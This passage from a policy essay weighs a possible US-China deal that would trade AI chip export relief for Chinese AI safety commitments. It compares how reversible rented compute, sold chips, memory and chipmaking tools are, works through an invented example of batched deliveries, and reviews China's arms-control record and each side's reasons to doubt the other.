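| High-bandwidth memory | Days for new shipments, never for delivered memory | The AI chips that contain it, and any stockpile |
| Chipmaking tools | Longer if allies have to agree, and never for delivered machines | The machines and all the chips they go on to make |

Washington could end a standstill quickly. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on a Monday in November 2026, and the rule took effect that Thursday. The department gave no prior notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

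Rented access is the most reversible of the concessions that would give China more compute. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, and Tang and Tran point out that the companies can revoke access in real time. The government might move more slowly. The November rule gives data centres that already serve large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

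A cut-off would hurt China, too. Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate was made before the effect of the November rule was known, so the actual share may be lower.

Some customers would be hard to find, though. They could use front companies or, as Tang and Tran describe, split a large job into many small rentals, each below the level that triggers a check. If ten clusters could share the work, officials might have to cut that level to a tenth, and cloud companies would then watch many more ordinary researchers and businesses. A deal would reduce this problem for customers who rented openly under it, but not for those who kept using front companies.

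Stopping exports would not remove the chips already delivered to China. McGuire said on the podcast that a halt would take a few years to have its full effect. American cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and the chips may work for longer. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its chips are in, but Tang and Tran say it seems to cover only Blackwell-class chips and can't turn them off.

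Engineers have proposed chips that would stop working unless their owner regularly loaded a new licence code. Washington could then cut off access to sold chips almost as easily as to rented ones. But Beijing already worries about hidden backdoors in the H200, and the licence would be a known way for Washington to disable a chip. Chinese companies would have little reason to pay full price for such a chip.

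Memory is as hard to recover as finished chips, because Huawei would build it into its own processors. Chipmaking tools are worse, because a factory can use them for a decade or more, and they would add to China's stock of chips every year. Washington could ask ASML and Tokyo Electron to stop servicing the tools, which would gradually reduce the factory's output, but it would need Dutch and Japanese help, and China is training its own engineers to service them.

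Another reason to keep chipmaking tools out of a deal is that they could help China build a separate supply chain, which would make a later cap on compute harder to check. Inspectors can follow new chips because so few companies can make them. For this reason, two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely partly on export controls on chipmaking tools.

### An invented example with four batches

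Dividing a deal into stages is a common way to protect both sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington agrees to sell China 400,000 chips in four equal batches, six months apart, and releases each batch only after an inspection of Chinese data centres. The first two inspections go well, so China receives 100,000 chips at the start and another 100,000 after six months. At the end of the first year, China turns the inspectors away, and Washington cancels the other two batches.

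China keeps 200,000 chips, half of what it was promised. If each chip works for five years, the first batch has four years left and the second has four and a half. In chip-years (one chip running for one year), the result looks like this:

| | Chips sold | Same capacity rented |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used while China complied | 150,000 chip-years | 150,000 chip-years |
| Compute left after it stopped | 850,000 chip-years | None, or about 50,000 if the cut-off took 90 days |

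China would have complied for one year and still had 85 percent of the delivered chips' compute left to use. If the chips were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, it could use them all together to exceed even the loosest cap, 10²⁷ operations, in about five months. If China had rented the same capacity, it would have kept only the models it had trained and what its engineers had learned.

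Delivering the chips in batches still helps, because otherwise China would have all 400,000 from the start. Smaller batches would help more. But once the fourth batch arrived, Washington would have nothing left to withhold, and China could stop complying the next day. Washington could avoid this by offering newer chips every year for as long as the deal lasted. The old chips would gradually fall behind, so China would have a reason to keep complying, but Washington would have to keep selling better chips to its main rival.

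Washington would still gain something from a deal that China later broke. A year of proper model testing by Chinese labs would be useful, especially if companies elsewhere used the time to fix weaknesses in their software. The deal would be worst for Washington if China broke it by publishing a dangerous model, because Washington could not get the chips back or undo the release.

### China's record on arms control

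McGuire gives two reasons to expect China to leave early. He says it views arms control with "extreme skepticism" and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. He doesn't give examples of broken commitments, but there are some, and China has mostly kept others.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a nuclear weapons state, which obliged it not to help other countries get such weapons. Two or three years later, a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to a laboratory in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. When the sale became public in 1996, the Clinton administration said it lacked evidence that China's leaders had knowingly approved it. The administration settled for a new Chinese promise not to help nuclear plants that international inspectors couldn't visit.

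The treaty also obliges China to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. This growth is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the treaty, but the obligation is vague, and the United States and Russia still have several thousand warheads each.

China's record on nuclear testing is better. It rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, exploded its first bomb the next year and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. In September 1996, two months after its last announced test, it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified that treaty. American officials have accused China of very small secret tests since 1996, which Beijing denies. If the accusations are wrong, China has kept for 30 years to a ban that isn't legally in force,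 even though it had carried out only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000.

Washington has also traded technology for Chinese promises before, with mixed results. In 1991 it restricted exports of satellites and fast computers to China because Chinese companies were helping Pakistan with missiles. It lifted sanctions the next year, after Beijing promised to follow international limits on missile exports. In 1993 it concluded that China had sent Pakistan more missile equipment and imposed sanctions again, then lifted them in 1994 in return for another promise.

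A later trade went better. In 1997 China promised not to begin any new nuclear projects in Iran, and Clinton cleared the way for American companies to sell nuclear reactors to China. Beijing seems to have largely kept that promise, although American intelligence agencies reported some questionable contacts with Iran.

So "poor" is fair for the missile promises but too harsh for the test ban. China kept its promises best when a breach would have been easy to see, such as a large nuclear explosion or a new reactor in Iran. It kept them worst when a breach involved small parts that a company could ship quietly and the government could deny knowing about. A handful of cases can't prove a rule, and some breaches may have gone unnoticed. But these cases suggest that Washington should trust a promise not to publish certain models more than a promise to test every model honestly.

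### Why Beijing would doubt Washington

Beijing can answer that Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them within three months, and that Congress may soon forbid what a president has promised. It also has good reason to be suspicious because Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had helped negotiate, in 2018, even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A president could make a stronger promise through a treaty, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

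The 2026 midterm elections have made a deal harder to keep. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver what he promised. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, was less concerned. She told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that Congress could complicate policy through hearings and investigations, but that Trump's preferences would still matter and Beijing's uncertainty was "not unlimited".

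Even a much simpler exchange, of farm purchases for tariff cuts, has run into trouble. American officials said before the summit that China hadn't fully honoured its pledges to buy more farm goods. Beijing wants Washington to carry out tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods before China commits to buying more. Soybean purchases are easy to verify, and neither government thinks soybeans are dangerous, yet each is waiting for the other to act. If the two countries can't manage this, Guo asked, "how do we talk about the broader deal?"

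Because of these doubts, Washington would prefer to rent compute to China, since it could cut off access at any time. Beijing would prefer to own the chips, so that Chinese companies' access to them wouldn't depend on who wins the next American election.

### Whether easing would make AI more dangerous

A more basic objection is that more chips would help Chinese labs build more powerful models sooner, and the safety commitments are meant to reduce the danger from such models. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that American rules would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories would make in 2026. If China bought the chips and then abandoned its commitments, the United States would have helped create the danger it was trying to prevent.

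The US government couldn't easily control who used the chips. Under the H200 rule in the Federal Register, the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. But Tang and Tran note that companies can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a front company, and American officials have few ways to check inside China.

Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable", so Washington should worry about how safe Chinese AI will be when it becomes very powerful. China will probably build such AI eventually, but a delay is still useful if researchers use the time to learn how to test and control it. A deal that gave China a dangerous ability a year sooner would be worthwhile only if its safety commitments achieved more than another year of research would have.

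If China obeyed a cap on training compute, it couldn't use the extra chips to train larger models, so it would mostly use them to serve more customers. That would help Chinese companies and pose little safety risk. But the same chips would let China exceed the cap quickly if it changed its mind, so Washington would need the inspections to work before it delivered many chips.

Smaller offers avoid most of the problem. A standstill wouldn't give China any chips it can't already get. It would stop Washington from closing loopholes, but Washington could end it within days. Rented access would speed up Chinese AI somewhat, though the cloud company could limit how much computing each customer used and would know the amount. That information would also help to check compliance with a cap, at least for training done on rented chips.

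The trade truce is already renewed for short periods. VOA reports that on 10 November 2026 China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods by just two months. An AI deal could work the same way. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of compute for three months, and renew the licences as long as Chinese labs let American testers try their models before release. If either side stopped, the other could stop soon afterwards without having lost much.

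An arrangement like that could plausibly hold, but it suits testing much better than a ban on dangerous open-weight models, because the harm from a single breach of the ban would outlast any three-month licence.
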